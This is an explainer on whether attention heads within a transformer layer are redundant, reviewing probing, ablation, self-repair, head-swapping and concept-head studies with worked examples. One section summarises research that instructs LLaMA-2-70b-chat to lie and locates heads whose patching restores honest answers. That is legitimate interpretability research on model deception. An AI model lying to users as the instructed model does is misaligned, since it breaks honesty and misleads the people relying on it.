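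The second part includes sampling error. If the test set has 200 items and a head's true accuracy is 76%, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.76 \times 0.24 / 200}$, or about 3.0 points. In the random-weights example, the expected variance within a layer is then roughly $1.4^2 + 3.0^2 \approx 11$ squared points. More than four fifths of that is noise from the small test set, so ranking these heads by accuracy would mostly reflect chance.

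In a second case, 4 of a layer's 32 heads have a true accuracy of 80% and the others are at 50%. The variance within this layer is about 98 squared points before sampling error and 110 with it, ten times as much as in the first case. If the layer averages have a standard deviation of 8 points in both models, differences between layers account for about 85% of the total variance in the first model and 37% in the second. This percentage also rises when the layers differ more from one another, so the variance within layers, minus the sampling error, is the better measure of how much heads differ.

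The subtraction is only approximate because researchers normally test all heads on the same items, and heads that pick up the same signal tend to get the same items wrong. Their errors are therefore correlated and add less to the spread within a layer than the formula predicts. Repeating the calculation on resampled test items accounts for this correlation.

### Copies or partial views?

Even when scores are truly equal, the heads may carry different information. In the random-weights example, each head encodes the same property with separate noise, so combining heads helps. A probe would score about 76% on one head, 84% on two, 92% on four and almost 100% on all 32. If the heads were exact copies, it would score 76% however many it read.

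The example also shows that a head can be dispensable without being a copy of another head. A probe on any 31 of the 32 heads would still be almost perfect. The residual stream would also keep the property, because the layer only adds to it.

Li and colleagues trained one probe on all heads in all layers. Its accuracy was 84.4%, only 1.1 points higher than that of the best single head, which suggests that the informative heads mostly carry the same information about truthfulness. But the combined probe had 131,072 inputs and fewer than 5,000 training pairs, so it may have missed some of the available information. However, compressing the inputs first made little difference. Some of the answers may also be impossible to classify from the model's activations.

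Guo and colleagues found more benefit from combining heads. They took the head with the highest training score in each layer and averaged the outputs of those heads' probes, which predicted truthfulness better than the best single layer. Heads from different layers therefore don't all make the same mistakes. Choosing the weights by a statistical criterion instead of weighting the layers equally changed the AUROC by at most 0.72 points. Repeating the experiment with several heads from one layer would tell us more about redundancy within a layer.

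### Does the model use what a probe can read?

Probes can succeed at many heads even if only a few of those heads affect the answer. In *Localizing Lying in Llama*, Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023) instructed LLaMA-2-70b-chat either to be honest or to lie about simple true-or-false statements. They trained probes on the outputs of all its heads under one instruction and tested them under the other. In the early and middle layers, many probes still worked, with up to about 90% accuracy. After roughly layer 23, many fell to as low as 10%. A score that low means the head still separates true from false statements, but in the opposite direction.

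Far fewer heads mattered when Campbell and colleagues ran a patching experiment. They copied the outputs of the 320 heads in layers 19 to 23 from the honest run into the lying run, then repeated this while leaving out one head at a time. Leaving out any one of 46 heads lowered the share of correct answers, while leaving out most of the others had no effect. Patching only the 46 raised accuracy on scientific facts from 4.4% to 83.0%. The search used only 50 statements, so it could not detect changes smaller than 2 percentage points. It would also miss a head whose contribution another patched head could replace.

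More accurate probes don't necessarily identify better places to intervene either. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) compared probe accuracy with patching success across 25 tasks, using the state of a whole layer instead of single heads. In Llama 3.1 8B, a task's probe AUROC was essentially unrelated to the share of patches that succeeded (correlation −0.12). In Qwen 2.5 7B the correlation was −0.57, but it shrank to −0.14 without six tasks that had only two possible answers. On those six tasks, probes were weaker and patches succeeded more often.

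### Four tests of what a head does

*Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, June 2026) separates four claims about a head that researchers often treat as one. A head is necessary if removing it harms a behaviour, and decodable if a probe can read information about the task from its output. It supports same-prompt repair if restoring its original output undoes the harm. It supports cross-prompt transfer if copying its output into a run on a different prompt makes the model carry out the first prompt's operation there, such as adding instead of subtracting.

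Quirke studied Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on five kinds of task: arithmetic, comparing numbers, properties of digits, dates, and clock times. For each model and task, Quirke searched for five heads whose removal harmed performance on that task more than on the others. The probes correctly identified the type of task from the five heads' combined output 76% to 93% of the time.

In the main example, the clock-time task in Qwen, removing the five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by 1.875 nats, making that answer about 6.5 times less likely. The largest drop on any other task was 0.486 nats. The most important of the five heads is in the first layer. Restoring its output at the prompt's tokens repaired 82% of the damage from removing it, while restoring it at the answer's tokens repaired only 6%. This head therefore seemed a good candidate for carrying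 the instruction to add or subtract.

Quirke then copied the head's output from a prompt about adding time into a matching prompt about subtracting time. The log-probability of the addition prompt's answer rose by 1.209, but this doesn't by itself show a successful transfer, because the rise was even larger, at 1.338, in a control where both prompts called for the same operation. Unrelated and impossible answers also became more likely. The head apparently carried general content from the other prompt. This makes sense for a head in the first layer, which can read only the tokens and not the results of earlier attention.

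Other controls used either source prompts with the same answer but a different operation, or random changes of matching size. Copying a prompt's own activations back into it had almost no effect, so the procedure wasn't disrupting the model. None of the heads Quirke put through the transfer test passed.

The case is weaker evidence that a model can ignore a readable operation. The accuracies of 76% to 93% are for telling types of task apart, and each type's fixed wording could be enough to identify it. Knowing that a question is about time doesn't reveal whether to add or subtract. For comparisons in Mistral, five heads together identified the type of task with 91% accuracy, but a probe on the leading head identified the requested comparison only 4% of the time. For dates, the leading head distinguished "before" from "after" with 56% accuracy, little better than guessing. It's therefore unsurprising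 if outputs like these fail to transfer an operation.

A head in Llama provides a somewhat better test. A probe on the head's output identified with 92% accuracy which digit property a prompt asked about, yet patching the head together with four others changed only 1.3% of answers. However, the patch covered the second half of the prompt, whereas this head mattered almost entirely at the answer's tokens. Quirke also found a direction in Qwen's residual stream that clearly separated addition from subtraction within longer calculations. Adding that direction never produced the other operation's answer in 32 attempts to turn addition into subtraction and 32 to do the reverse.

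The transfer tests covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task, with 25 prompts per task and no complete set of confidence intervals. The method might also miss a head that did carry an operation. In Qwen, adding a known task vector to a prompt that left the task open raised the success rate from 27% to 80%, but the same vector could not override an explicit instruction to do the opposite. In a tiny model trained for the purpose, an override worked in one of three training runs, and the other two were inconclusive. Quirke therefore doesn't conclude that the heads lack a transferable operation.

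When probe scores are nearly equal across heads, the ranking may be little more than noise, so it is a poor basis for choosing which head to edit. Nearly equal scores also don't show that a randomly chosen head represents the whole layer. Large, repeatable differences are more useful for deciding which heads to test first, but a low score doesn't rule a head out, because changing a head can alter the model's answer even if a probe can't detect the property there.

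## What happens when heads are removed, singly or together?

Ablating a head tests whether the model depends on it, which probes can't do. Removing a single head usually does little damage, perhaps because the head is idle, another head in its layer duplicates it, or later layers make up for its loss.

### One head at a time

The best-known evidence comes from the 2019 paper *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, which examined a model that translates English into French. The model's encoder, the part that reads the English sentence, has six layers of sixteen heads. The researchers set each of the 96 heads to zero, one at a time, and measured the BLEU score, which compares machine translations with human ones. The intact model scored 36.05. Removing a head changed the score significantly in only eight cases, and in four of them the score improved. The largest drop from removing a single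 head was 0.53 points.

The researchers then reduced one layer at a time to its single best head. In a version of BERT trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, this never reduced accuracy significantly. In the translation model, it made little difference for most layers. But that model also has separate attention layers that carry information from the English sentence to the French side, and reducing the last of these to one head lowered the BLEU score by more than 13 points.

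The share of heads that can be removed is much smaller across a whole model than in a single layer. A single BERT layer could lose 11 of its 12 heads, or 92%, but the researchers could remove only about 40% of heads across the whole model before accuracy fell sharply, and only about 20% in the translation model. A layer can apparently work with one head partly because the other layers are intact. A smaller translation model became able to work with fewer heads only as it trained. After one or two passes through the training data, its performance fell in proportion to the number of heads removed. From the tenth pass onward, it could lose up to 40% of its heads and keep 85% to 90% of its score.

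Voita and colleagues also concluded in 2019 that a model needs only some of its heads to perform well, and later findings on large language models are mostly consistent with this. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* removed single heads from Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B and tested each model on a broad multiple-choice exam. Removing heads that attend mainly to the first token made almost no difference. Removing other heads had more varied effects and sometimes lowered accuracy, most noticeably in Gemma, which has 272 heads, compared with more than 1,000 in each of the other two models. The researchers suggest that a model with fewer heads has less redundancy per head.

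Heads that attend to the first token are probably dispensable because they do little, not because other heads duplicate them. They also seem more dispensable when the model is judged by multiple-choice tests than by how well it predicts ordinary text. Removing such heads from Llama-3.1-8B at a pruning ratio of 25% lowered average accuracy on a set of these tests only from 67.3% to 63.1%, but raised perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text, from 7.71 to 20.55.

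Removing heads can have little effect even when they seem to have a clear function. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) selected heads in Pythia-410M, a small research model, that appeared to help distinguish the meanings of ambiguous words. Removing them reduced the model's ability to distinguish those meanings very slightly on average, and not at all at the layer where it did best. The study suggests that the functions of heads overlap. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) likewise found that removing single heads made no significant difference on most examples, and concluded that many heads share the work of carrying information from the image to the text. Neither result rules out the possibility that later layers compensated for the missing heads.

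### Four heads where two are enough

Suppose four heads in a layer each add one unit of evidence for the right answer, and the model needs at least two units to give it. Removing any one or two heads leaves enough evidence, so the answer stays the same. Removing three leaves only one unit, and the model gets the answer wrong. A researcher who tried all four single removals and all six pairs would see no change and might conclude that none of the heads matters. A layer of 32 heads has 4,960 sets of three to try.

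Measuring the probability of the answer, and not only whether it is right, helps less than one might hope. Suppose that with $E$ units of evidence the model gives the right answer the probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-4(E - 1.5)}}$$

so that the right answer is the more likely one whenever $E$ is at least 2. The effects of removing heads are then:

| Heads removed | Evidence left | Probability of right answer | Loss of log-probability (nats) |
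|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 99.995% | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 99.75% | 0.002 |
| 2 | 2 | 88.1% | 0.127 |
| 3 | 1 | 11.9% | 2.127 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.25% | 6.002 |

Removing each of the four heads alone produces drops in log-probability that add up to about 0.01 nats, while removing all four together lowers it by 6 nats, roughly 600 times as much. This is because the probability starts close to its maximum, so removing the first units of evidence barely reduces it.

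Removing heads in random combinations shows their effects better than removing them one at a time. Suppose a researcher removes each of the other three heads with probability $r$, then checks whether the fourth affects the answer. It does so only if exactly one of the other three remains, which happens with probability $3(1-r)r^2$. This probability is zero for ordinary single-head ablation, where $r$ is zero, but about 4% when $r$ is 12.5% and 42% when $r$ is 75%. Removing many heads at once has a similar advantage in experiments. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* estimated each head's importance by randomly removing 12.5% to 87.5% of heads. When more than 50% were removed, the method needed fewer heads to account for the model's answers equally well.

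Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, also used random combinations, and found that a few heads can matter a great deal. They set random subsets of heads to zero, recorded the model's accuracy $y_m$ in each test $m$, and fitted

$$y_m = \beta_0 + \sum_j \Phi_{mj}\, x_j + \varepsilon_m$$

where $\Phi_{mj}$ is 1 if test $m$ removed head $j$ and 0 otherwise. The estimate of $x_j$ is the change in accuracy that comes with removing head $j$, and the fitting procedure favours solutions in which most of these estimates are zero. In Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, removing only the five heads with the most negative estimates lowered performance on the chosen task by up to 60%, while largely preserving performance on unrelated tasks. The tasks included mathematics and writing code.

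This is compatible with the finding that most heads are dispensable, since five heads are a tiny fraction of these models' total, but it shows that the remaining heads can't always take over. Keeping the five heads and removing most of the others also gave poor results, so the five are necessary but far from sufficient. The equation assumes that the effects of removing heads add up, and treats any interaction between them as noise. In the four-head example, each head would still get a negative estimate, because removing it matters in some of the random combinations. But the estimate would depend on how many heads the researcher removed at a time, and the equation couldn't represent the rule that any two are enough.

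Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, tested how removing heads affects copying in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. The model read a block of random tokens twice, and Wang measured how much better it predicted the second copy than the first. Researchers attribute this ability to induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever followed it. Replacing the outputs of the five known induction heads with their averages eliminated 60.8% of the improvement. Doing the same to a group of 30 heads that included those five eliminated 94.7%, compared with a median of 1.9% for random groups with the same number of heads in each layer.

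Wang describes the other 25 heads as nearly inert on their own and as carrying redundant machinery. Some may only supply information to the five induction heads, but that can't explain the additional damage, because removing those five had already cut off anything that passed through them. At least some of the 25 must therefore support copying by another route. The group spans at least eight of the model's twelve layers, so the result doesn't show that heads in the same layer back each other up.

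### Swapping heads between layers

*No Free Swap* (Garcia, May 2026) tested replacing heads instead of removing them, using GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers of 16 heads. Garcia chose five pairs of layers that had seemed similar in whole-layer tests, such as layers 4 and 5. In each pair, Garcia took one head at a time in the first layer and overwrote its query, key, value and output matrices with those of a head from the second. The KL divergence between the model's original and altered predictions, which is zero if they are identical, was below 0.005 for all 80 swaps.

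Garcia takes this as a reason to compress models by whole layers. All sixteen of a layer's heads seemed about equally interchangeable with those of the other layer, so Garcia argues that pruning individual heads in such layers has no advantage over removing the layer. If only four had been interchangeable, it might make sense to replace those four and keep the rest. Garcia did not directly compare pruning heads with removing layers.

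The swaps also do not show that heads within a layer are redundant, because each one brought in a head from a different layer. They are only weak evidence that heads in different layers are similar. Overwriting a head also removes it, and in most models removing one head has little effect whatever takes its place. Random weights of the same size, or zeros, might have done equally little damage. Without these controls, a small divergence could mean either that the new head does the same job or that the old one was hardly needed. The second explanation is more likely if Garcia paired heads by their position in the layer, because head 3 in layer 4 has no particular connection to head 3 in layer 5.

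Changing whole layers had much larger effects. For layers 4 and 5, overwriting one layer with the other gave a divergence of 0.036, about 24 times the average for a single head. The sixteen single-head effects add up to about 0.024, and a whole-layer swap also replaces the feedforward part, so these results show no sign of the extreme non-additivity in the four-head example. The comparison is a little uncertain because the paper also lists 0.001 as the average over both directions of the same swap, yet if the worse direction is 0.036, the average must be at least 0.018. The 0.036 figure is more plausible, since giving layer 5 the weights of layer 4 raised the model's perplexity by 6.6%, which corresponds to an increase in loss of about 0.064 nats per token.

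Removing all of layer 5 raised perplexity by 5.1%. Removing layers 5, 13 and 15 together raised it by 22.3%, more than the 17% sum of their separate effects. These three are among the most dispensable layers in the model. Removing the least similar layer raised perplexity from 19 to more than 9,000.

Even for whole layers, the choice of test affects which ones look redundant. Garcia also tested layers by swapping the order in which two of them ran. In Qwen3-8B, removing three layers chosen by this test raised perplexity by 10.2%, while removing three chosen by the overwriting test raised it by 48.1%. In Llama-3.1-8B, the increases were similar, at 40.3% and 39.1%. Two layers can work in either order even when one cannot replace the other.

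### How later layers compensate

In the examples so far, the redundancy existed before any head was removed. Some models also change what they compute after a removal. A 2024 post, *Redundant Attention Heads in Large Language Models For In Context Learning*, describes an example in Llama-3-8B. The model saw pairs of numbers such as (28, 59) and (13, 29), in which the second number is twice the first plus three, and had to complete another pair. To find where the model works out the rule, the residual stream from this run was copied into a run without examples. The rule began to carry over at layer 12.

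Removing every attention head in layers 10 and 11 hardly changed the model's answer. Copying the residual stream from one run to another now transferred the rule only from layer 14, and heads in layer 13 became strongly active. After layer 13's heads were also removed, the rule transferred only from layer 16, with strong activity in layer 15. The model still answered correctly without layer 15's heads, but copying the residual stream now transferred something close to the first run's answer instead of the rule. This informal study covered one task and reported no error rates. Because it removed the heads of whole layers, it is evidence of redundancy between layers but does not show whether heads in the same layer duplicate one another.

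McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured this kind of compensation in a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter language model from DeepMind. They used 1,209 prompts that test factual knowledge, such as which sport a player is known for. They replaced the output of a whole attention layer with its output on other prompts, then measured how the direct effects of the remaining layers changed. A component's direct effect is the amount its output adds to the score, or logit, of a particular next token, excluding its effects through later components.

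In one example, removing the attention output of layer 18 caused attention in layer 20 to contribute more to the model's preferred answer. Some feedforward layers normally lower that answer's score, and they lowered it less when the attention layer that had been raising it was removed. For middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. The model showed this self-repair despite being trained without dropout, which forces a network to cope with missing parts during training and was one earlier explanation of the effect.

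Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same phenomenon with single heads and ordinary text. They define self-repair as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

where the first term is the actual change in the correct token's score and the second is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head adds 0.5 to the score and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$. Many heads in later layers showed some self-repair, in several families of models. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly from one token to the next, sometimes exceeding the original loss.

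Part of it comes from simple rescaling. Before a model converts the final residual stream into scores, it divides the stream by a factor $S$ proportional to its length. Removing a head that agrees with the rest of the stream makes the stream shorter, so the factor falls to $S'$ and everything that remains counts for more:

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

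For example, if the correct token's score is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02, then the first term is $0.02 \times 15 = 0.3$ and the second is $1.02 \times (-0.5) = -0.51$, so the score falls by only 0.21. The 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the loss, even though no other component changes its output. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they regard this as a rough indication.

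Individual neurons in the feedforward layers account for some of the remaining self-repair. Like the layers that McGrath and colleagues describe, these neurons lower a token's score after earlier components have raised it, and lower it less when one of those components is missing. A few neurons often produce much of the effect. For one head in Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in more than 40% of cases. Different neurons respond on different texts, so someone editing the model can't prevent self-repair by disabling a fixed few.

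Other heads in the same layer can't contribute to this adjustment, because their outputs on a fixed text don't change. If they supply enough evidence to preserve the answer, as in the four-head example, they were already supplying it before the removal. Rescaling can increase their influence on the final scores, but it does the same for everything else in the stream. When the model is generating text, however, removing a head may lead it to choose a different word. That word becomes part of the input, and every head may then behave differently.

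An editor can therefore distinguish the two kinds of redundancy by running the model on a fixed text, removing a head, and holding all later components and the rescaling factor at their original values. If the answer stays the same, the remaining heads and layers were already contributing enough to produce it. If the answer changes with these values held fixed but stays the same when later components can respond, self-repair is preserving it.

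The cause of self-repair is unclear. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training occasionally breaks components, which would favour networks that can cope. Rushing and Nanda suggest that many components improve the same running guess at the next word, so a later head performs a task if an earlier one hasn't. They observe informally that models don't seem to compensate for the loss of induction heads or heads that attend to the previous token. They also warn that some self-repair may be a side effect of putting a model into a state it would never reach by itself.

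### When zero and the average disagree

Rushing and Nanda tested three replacements for the output of a last-layer head in Pythia-160M, using the tokens for which the head had the largest direct effect. Rescaling amplified the remaining scores on 100% of these tokens when the output was replaced with zero, 98.75% when it was replaced with its average, and 90.66% when it was replaced with the head's output on other text. For another head in that layer, replacing a helpful output with zero sometimes raised the correct token's score.

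The measured effect of removing a head can depend heavily on whether its output is set to zero or replaced with its average. In a May 2026 experiment on Google's Gemma-2-2B, a researcher trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal vectors down into many features, on the output of layer 12. One feature responded when a word or phrase appeared for the second time. The researcher then removed the layer's heads one at a time on 2,000 random sequences containing a repeated token. Setting head 3's output to zero weakened the feature by 57%, the largest drop reported for any head, which suggested that head 3 drives the feature. Replacing the head's output with its average instead strengthened the feature by 7%.

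The two methods remove different things. A head's output $o$ on a given token consists of its average $\bar{o}$ and a deviation from that average:

$$o = \bar{o} + (o - \bar{o})$$

Setting the head's output to zero removes both its average and its deviation from that average, while replacing the output with its average removes only the deviation. Suppose a feature has strength 7, of which 4 comes from the head's average output. Zeroing the head lowers the strength to 3, a fall of 57%, but substituting the average leaves it at 7. In that case the feature relies on a constant contribution from the head, but the head provides no information about whether a word has been repeated.

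The average may not be the right comparison, because it came from the same sequences, all of which contain a repeated token. If head 3 signals each repetition, the average will include some of that signal, and substituting it could keep the feature active. Replacing the head's output with its output on sequences without any repetition would help settle this. The two methods sometimes agree. When the researcher removed head 6, a second feature, related to repeated phrasing, weakened by about 30% with either replacement. These effect sizes come from one training run of the autoencoder and might differ in another.

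This complicates comparisons between the studies above. The 2019 translation experiments, the work on heads that attend to the first token, and Bair and colleagues used zeros, Wang used averages, and McGrath and colleagues used outputs from other prompts. When zeroing a head does little damage, the method is unlikely to have exaggerated the head's importance, although rescaling may have hidden part of the loss. Large effects are harder to interpret. When Bair and colleagues removed five heads for each task, unrelated abilities stayed largely intact, which argues against general disruption, but some of the lost performance could still come from removing a constant rather than information about the task.

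## Which studies find heads in one layer doing different jobs?

Heads that a model needs for a task often have distinct jobs, and even a head it doesn't need for that task may have one. Researchers have identified such jobs in translation models, GPT-2 Small and recent language models. Studies that compare heads within a layer are the most useful for judging redundancy, because heads in different layers receive different input and could differ for that reason alone.

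### Positional, syntactic and rare-word heads

In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) examined models that translate English into Russian, German or French, each with 48 heads in the encoder. They estimated how much each head contributed to the model's top prediction for the next word. In every layer, a few heads contributed far more than the others. They identified three functions by looking at where these heads attended.

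"Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention" defines a head as positional if its largest attention weight falls on the same neighbouring position, either the previous token or the next one, at least 90% of the time. A head is syntactic if that weight falls on a grammatically related word at least 10% more often than a rule that always picks the most common distance between two words with that relation. In a model trained on film subtitles, the best head for finding an object's verb was right 84% of the time, compared with 46% for the rule. For linking nouns and adjectives, the best head scored 81% and the rule scored 80%, so position alone could explain that result.

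The third function is attending to the rarest words in the sentence. Voita and colleagues found a first-layer head that does this in every model they examined, and it was by far the most important head in its layer.

They then tested whether the models needed the remaining heads. They multiplied each head's output by a gate $g_h$ between 0 and 1 and continued training with a penalty on open gates:

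$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{translation}} + \lambda \sum_{h}\big(1 - P(g_h = 0)\big)$$

The gates are random during training, but almost all of them end up firmly open or closed, and a larger $\lambda$ closes more of them. For English to Russian, closing 38 of the 48 gates lowered the BLEU score by only 0.15 points. On the easier subtitle data, closing 44 lowered it by 0.25. The heads with recognisable positional and syntactic functions were mostly the last to be removed, and a model with 17 heads left still had every function that Voita and colleagues had identified.

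These figures are much higher than the roughly 20% of heads that the other 2019 translation study could remove, probably because the encoder kept training while the gates closed. Voita and colleagues froze the decoder so that lost functions couldn't move there, but functions could still move from one encoder head to another. Some of the surviving heads performed several functions. In the full models, several heads seemed to track the same grammatical relation, so a head with a recognisable function may not be the only one that performs it.

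### Induction heads and a circuit of 26 heads

Induction heads have one of the best-understood functions in language models. Suppose a text contains "Ada Lovelace" and later "Ada" again, and that each word is one token. The model can predict "Lovelace" in three steps:

1. A head in an earlier layer attends from each token to the one before it. At "Lovelace", it writes into the residual stream that the previous token was "Ada".
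2. At the second "Ada", an induction head in a later layer forms a query from the current token. Its keys depend on what the earlier head wrote, so the query matches the key at "Lovelace".
3. The induction head therefore attends to "Lovelace", copies it, and raises its score as the next token.

If $P$ is the earlier head and $I$ the induction head, the part of the attention score that does this (before scaling) is

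$$\left(x_i W_Q^I\right) \cdot \left(x_{j-1}\, W_V^P W_O^P W_K^I\right)$$

An induction head's attention score from token $i$ to token $j$ is large when token $i$ is the same as token $j-1$. The induction head and the previous-token head it relies on must be in different layers, because heads in the same layer can't read one another's output. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) proposes that induction heads may account for most of language models' ability to learn from examples in their input.

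Induction heads are also part of a larger circuit in GPT-2 Small, which researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, described in 2022. Bau Lab's *Circuit Discovery*, a course page, describes this work as one of the first attempts to trace everything a model does on a task. The circuit completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". It consists of 26 heads in seven classes. Some heads detect that "John" has appeared twice. Others use this to steer the final heads away from "John", and the final heads copy the remaining name to the output.

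One layer can contain several classes of heads. Of the twelve heads in layer 10, one copies the correct name, one lowers that name's score, and four are backups that contribute mainly when the usual name-copying heads are missing. This backup behavior is a form of self-repair. So the layer contains both heads with opposite effects and heads that can replace one another.

### Critical and replaceable heads in the same layer

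*HydraHead*, from June 2026, gives more systematic evidence about heads in the same layer. Tan and colleagues hid a piece of information, such as a long number, in a text and asked Qwen3-1.7B to retrieve it. They then applied activation patching to each head, using a second text in which another number of the same length replaced the original. Let $m(x)$ be the amount by which the model's scores favour the original number over the replacement, let $x'$ be the altered text, and let $o^h$ be the output of head $h$. The head's importance is

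$$E_h = \frac{m(x) - m\big(x;\ o^h \leftarrow o^h(x')\big)}{m(x) - m(x')}$$

A head's score is 0 if swapping its output makes no difference, and 1 if the swap has as much effect as changing the text itself. Tan and colleagues held the outputs of later attention heads fixed, which stopped those heads from compensating. They then looked for heads that matter because they supply information to the important ones.

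Tan and colleagues call 29 of the model's 448 heads critical, with importance scores of at least 0.01, and 407 replaceable, with scores below 0.005. Ten of the 28 layers contained at least one critical head and several replaceable ones. Tan and colleagues also calculated a Gini coefficient for each layer, which is 0 if all heads are equally important and about 0.94 if only one of sixteen matters. It averaged 0.62 and ranged from 0.40 to 0.92.

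Removing the top-ranked heads, about 1% of the total, reduced retrieval accuracy from nearly perfect to a small fraction. Removing the same number of randomly chosen heads did far less damage. This confirms that the ranking identifies heads the model needs for retrieval, although the random heads don't seem to have been drawn from the same layers as the top-ranked ones.

However, "replaceable" describes each head on its own. If each of the 407 heads had an importance just below 0.005, their scores would add up to about 2, twice the effect of changing the text. The real total may be much lower, but the classification doesn't show that the model could lose all of them at once.

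Tan and colleagues offer two further, weaker signs that heads in a layer differ. One is that most layers contain a pair of heads whose outputs are nearly perpendicular. That pair is the least similar in its layer, and the average similarity is higher. The model's residual stream has 2,048 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a cosine similarity within a few hundredths of zero. A layer of sixteen heads has 120 pairs, so it would be surprising if none were close to perpendicular.

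The other sign comes from converting each head's output directly into next-token scores. In the middle and later layers, the sixteen heads gave their highest scores to many different tokens. But even a nearly inactive head has a top-scoring token, so this doesn't show that each head has a job the model relies on.

### Full attention for selected heads only

Tan and colleagues used their ranking to reduce the computation the model needs for long texts. In ordinary "full" attention, a head compares the current token with every earlier one. Linear attention instead keeps a running summary of fixed size, which is faster but loses detail. The team kept full attention in 25% of the heads, converted the rest to linear attention, and trained the new model to imitate the original.

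If heads in a layer were interchangeable, it wouldn't matter which ones kept full attention. The table gives retrieval accuracy for four ways of choosing those heads. In the harder test, the text contains several similar items and the model has to find the right one. The original model was built for texts of up to 32,000 tokens, and the longer texts ranged from 64,000 to 256,000 tokens.

| Heads that keep full attention | Easier test, up to 32,000 tokens | Easier test, longer texts | Harder test, up to 32,000 tokens | Harder test, longer texts |
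|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random quarter of each layer | 87.1% | 65.3% | 27.7% | 17.4% |
| Most important quarter of each layer | 91.1% | 65.2% | 35.1% | 16.0% |
| Random quarter of the whole model | 59.4% | 33.0% | 16.6% | 5.3% |
| Most important quarter of the whole model | 98.7% | 81.7% | 38.4% | 25.9% |

Comparing the first two rows tests for redundancy within a layer, because both keep the same number of full-attention heads in every layer. Choosing the important heads improved results by 4 and 7 points on texts of up to 32,000 tokens, but it didn't help on longer ones. The largest gains came from also letting the number of full-attention heads vary between layers, so much of the benefit may come from identifying the right layers. An experiment could separate the two effects by keeping the last row's number of full-attention heads in each layer but choosing those heads at random.

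Dividing the work by head also had advantages over converting whole layers. With each head's output also rescaled, the head-based model scored 31.0% on a set of difficult reasoning tests. Among the models that kept full attention in a quarter of their layers, the one best at long-text retrieval scored 19.8%, though it used a different kind of linear attention, so the comparison isn't exact. After training on about 15 billion tokens, the head-based model still scored 94.5% on the easier test at 256,000 tokens, where the original model scored zero.

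The converted model's reasoning didn't recover completely, scoring 50.6% compared with the original's 54.0%. On school mathematics problems, it scored 52.8%, down from the original's 69.5%. Some heads that seemed replaceable for retrieval may be needed for mathematics, though the loss could also come from the conversion or the new training data.

Accuracy on the harder test at up to 32,000 tokens fell from 38.4% to 18.7% when only 10% of heads, about 45, kept full attention, even though that should be enough to include all 29 critical ones. Tan and colleagues suggest that their importance scores may be incomplete or that the training method may not work with so few full-attention heads. A third possibility is that many small contributions from the "replaceable" heads add up.

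### Heads tied to particular concepts

Basile and colleagues looked for heads that write particular kinds of words, such as colours or countries. A language model has a vector for each token in its vocabulary, and a token's score increases as the final residual stream points more strongly along that vector. Basile and colleagues collected a head's outputs on many inputs and tried to rebuild them from as few token vectors as possible. At each step, their method selects the vector $D_j$ that best matches whatever remains unexplained across all $n$ inputs:

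$$j^* = \arg\max_j \sum_{s=1}^{n} \left| D_j \cdot r_s \right|$$

Here $r_s$ is the unexplained part of the head's output on input $s$. The method then refits all the vectors selected so far, recalculates $r_s$, and repeats. For one head in layer 25 of Mistral-7B, the first five tokens were all names of months. For a head in layer 24, they were all nationalities or similar words, such as "British" and "European".

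To find the heads for a given concept, Basile and colleagues restricted the method to tokens related to that concept and ranked heads by how much of their output's variance those tokens explained. They then reversed the sign of the top heads' outputs or multiplied the outputs by five. For comparison, they did the same to randomly chosen heads, matching the number selected in each layer and excluding the selected heads. This directly tests whether any other heads in the same layer would have the same effect.

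In LLaVA-NeXT-7B, which describes images, it clearly made a difference which heads they changed. The table shows how often words for a concept appeared in captions after a change to 16 heads, as a percentage of the original frequency:

| Concept | Selected heads reversed | Random heads reversed | Selected heads × 5 | Random heads × 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | 18% | 115% | 139% | 102% |
| Sentiments | 10% | 132% | 497% | 88% |
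| Quantities | 10% | 103% | 150% | 96% |

Reversing the selected heads left caption quality at 83% to 98% of its original level. For example, the caption "A small dachshund wearing a pink sweater" lost only the word "pink".

The effects varied more in image classification. Reversing eight selected heads reduced accuracy on traffic signs to 1% of its original level, while reversing random heads in the same layers left it at 95%. On textures, reversing even 16 selected heads left accuracy at 94% of its original level, which Basile and colleagues take as a hint that more heads share that task.

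Reversing a head is a stronger intervention than removing it, because it subtracts the head's output twice. In the earlier example of four heads that each add one unit of evidence, reversing one head would leave two units, the same as removing two heads. The experiments therefore show that the selected heads can push the model towards or away from a concept, which their neighbours mostly can't, but not that the model would lose the concept if these heads were removed.

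### How training can produce specialised and redundant heads together

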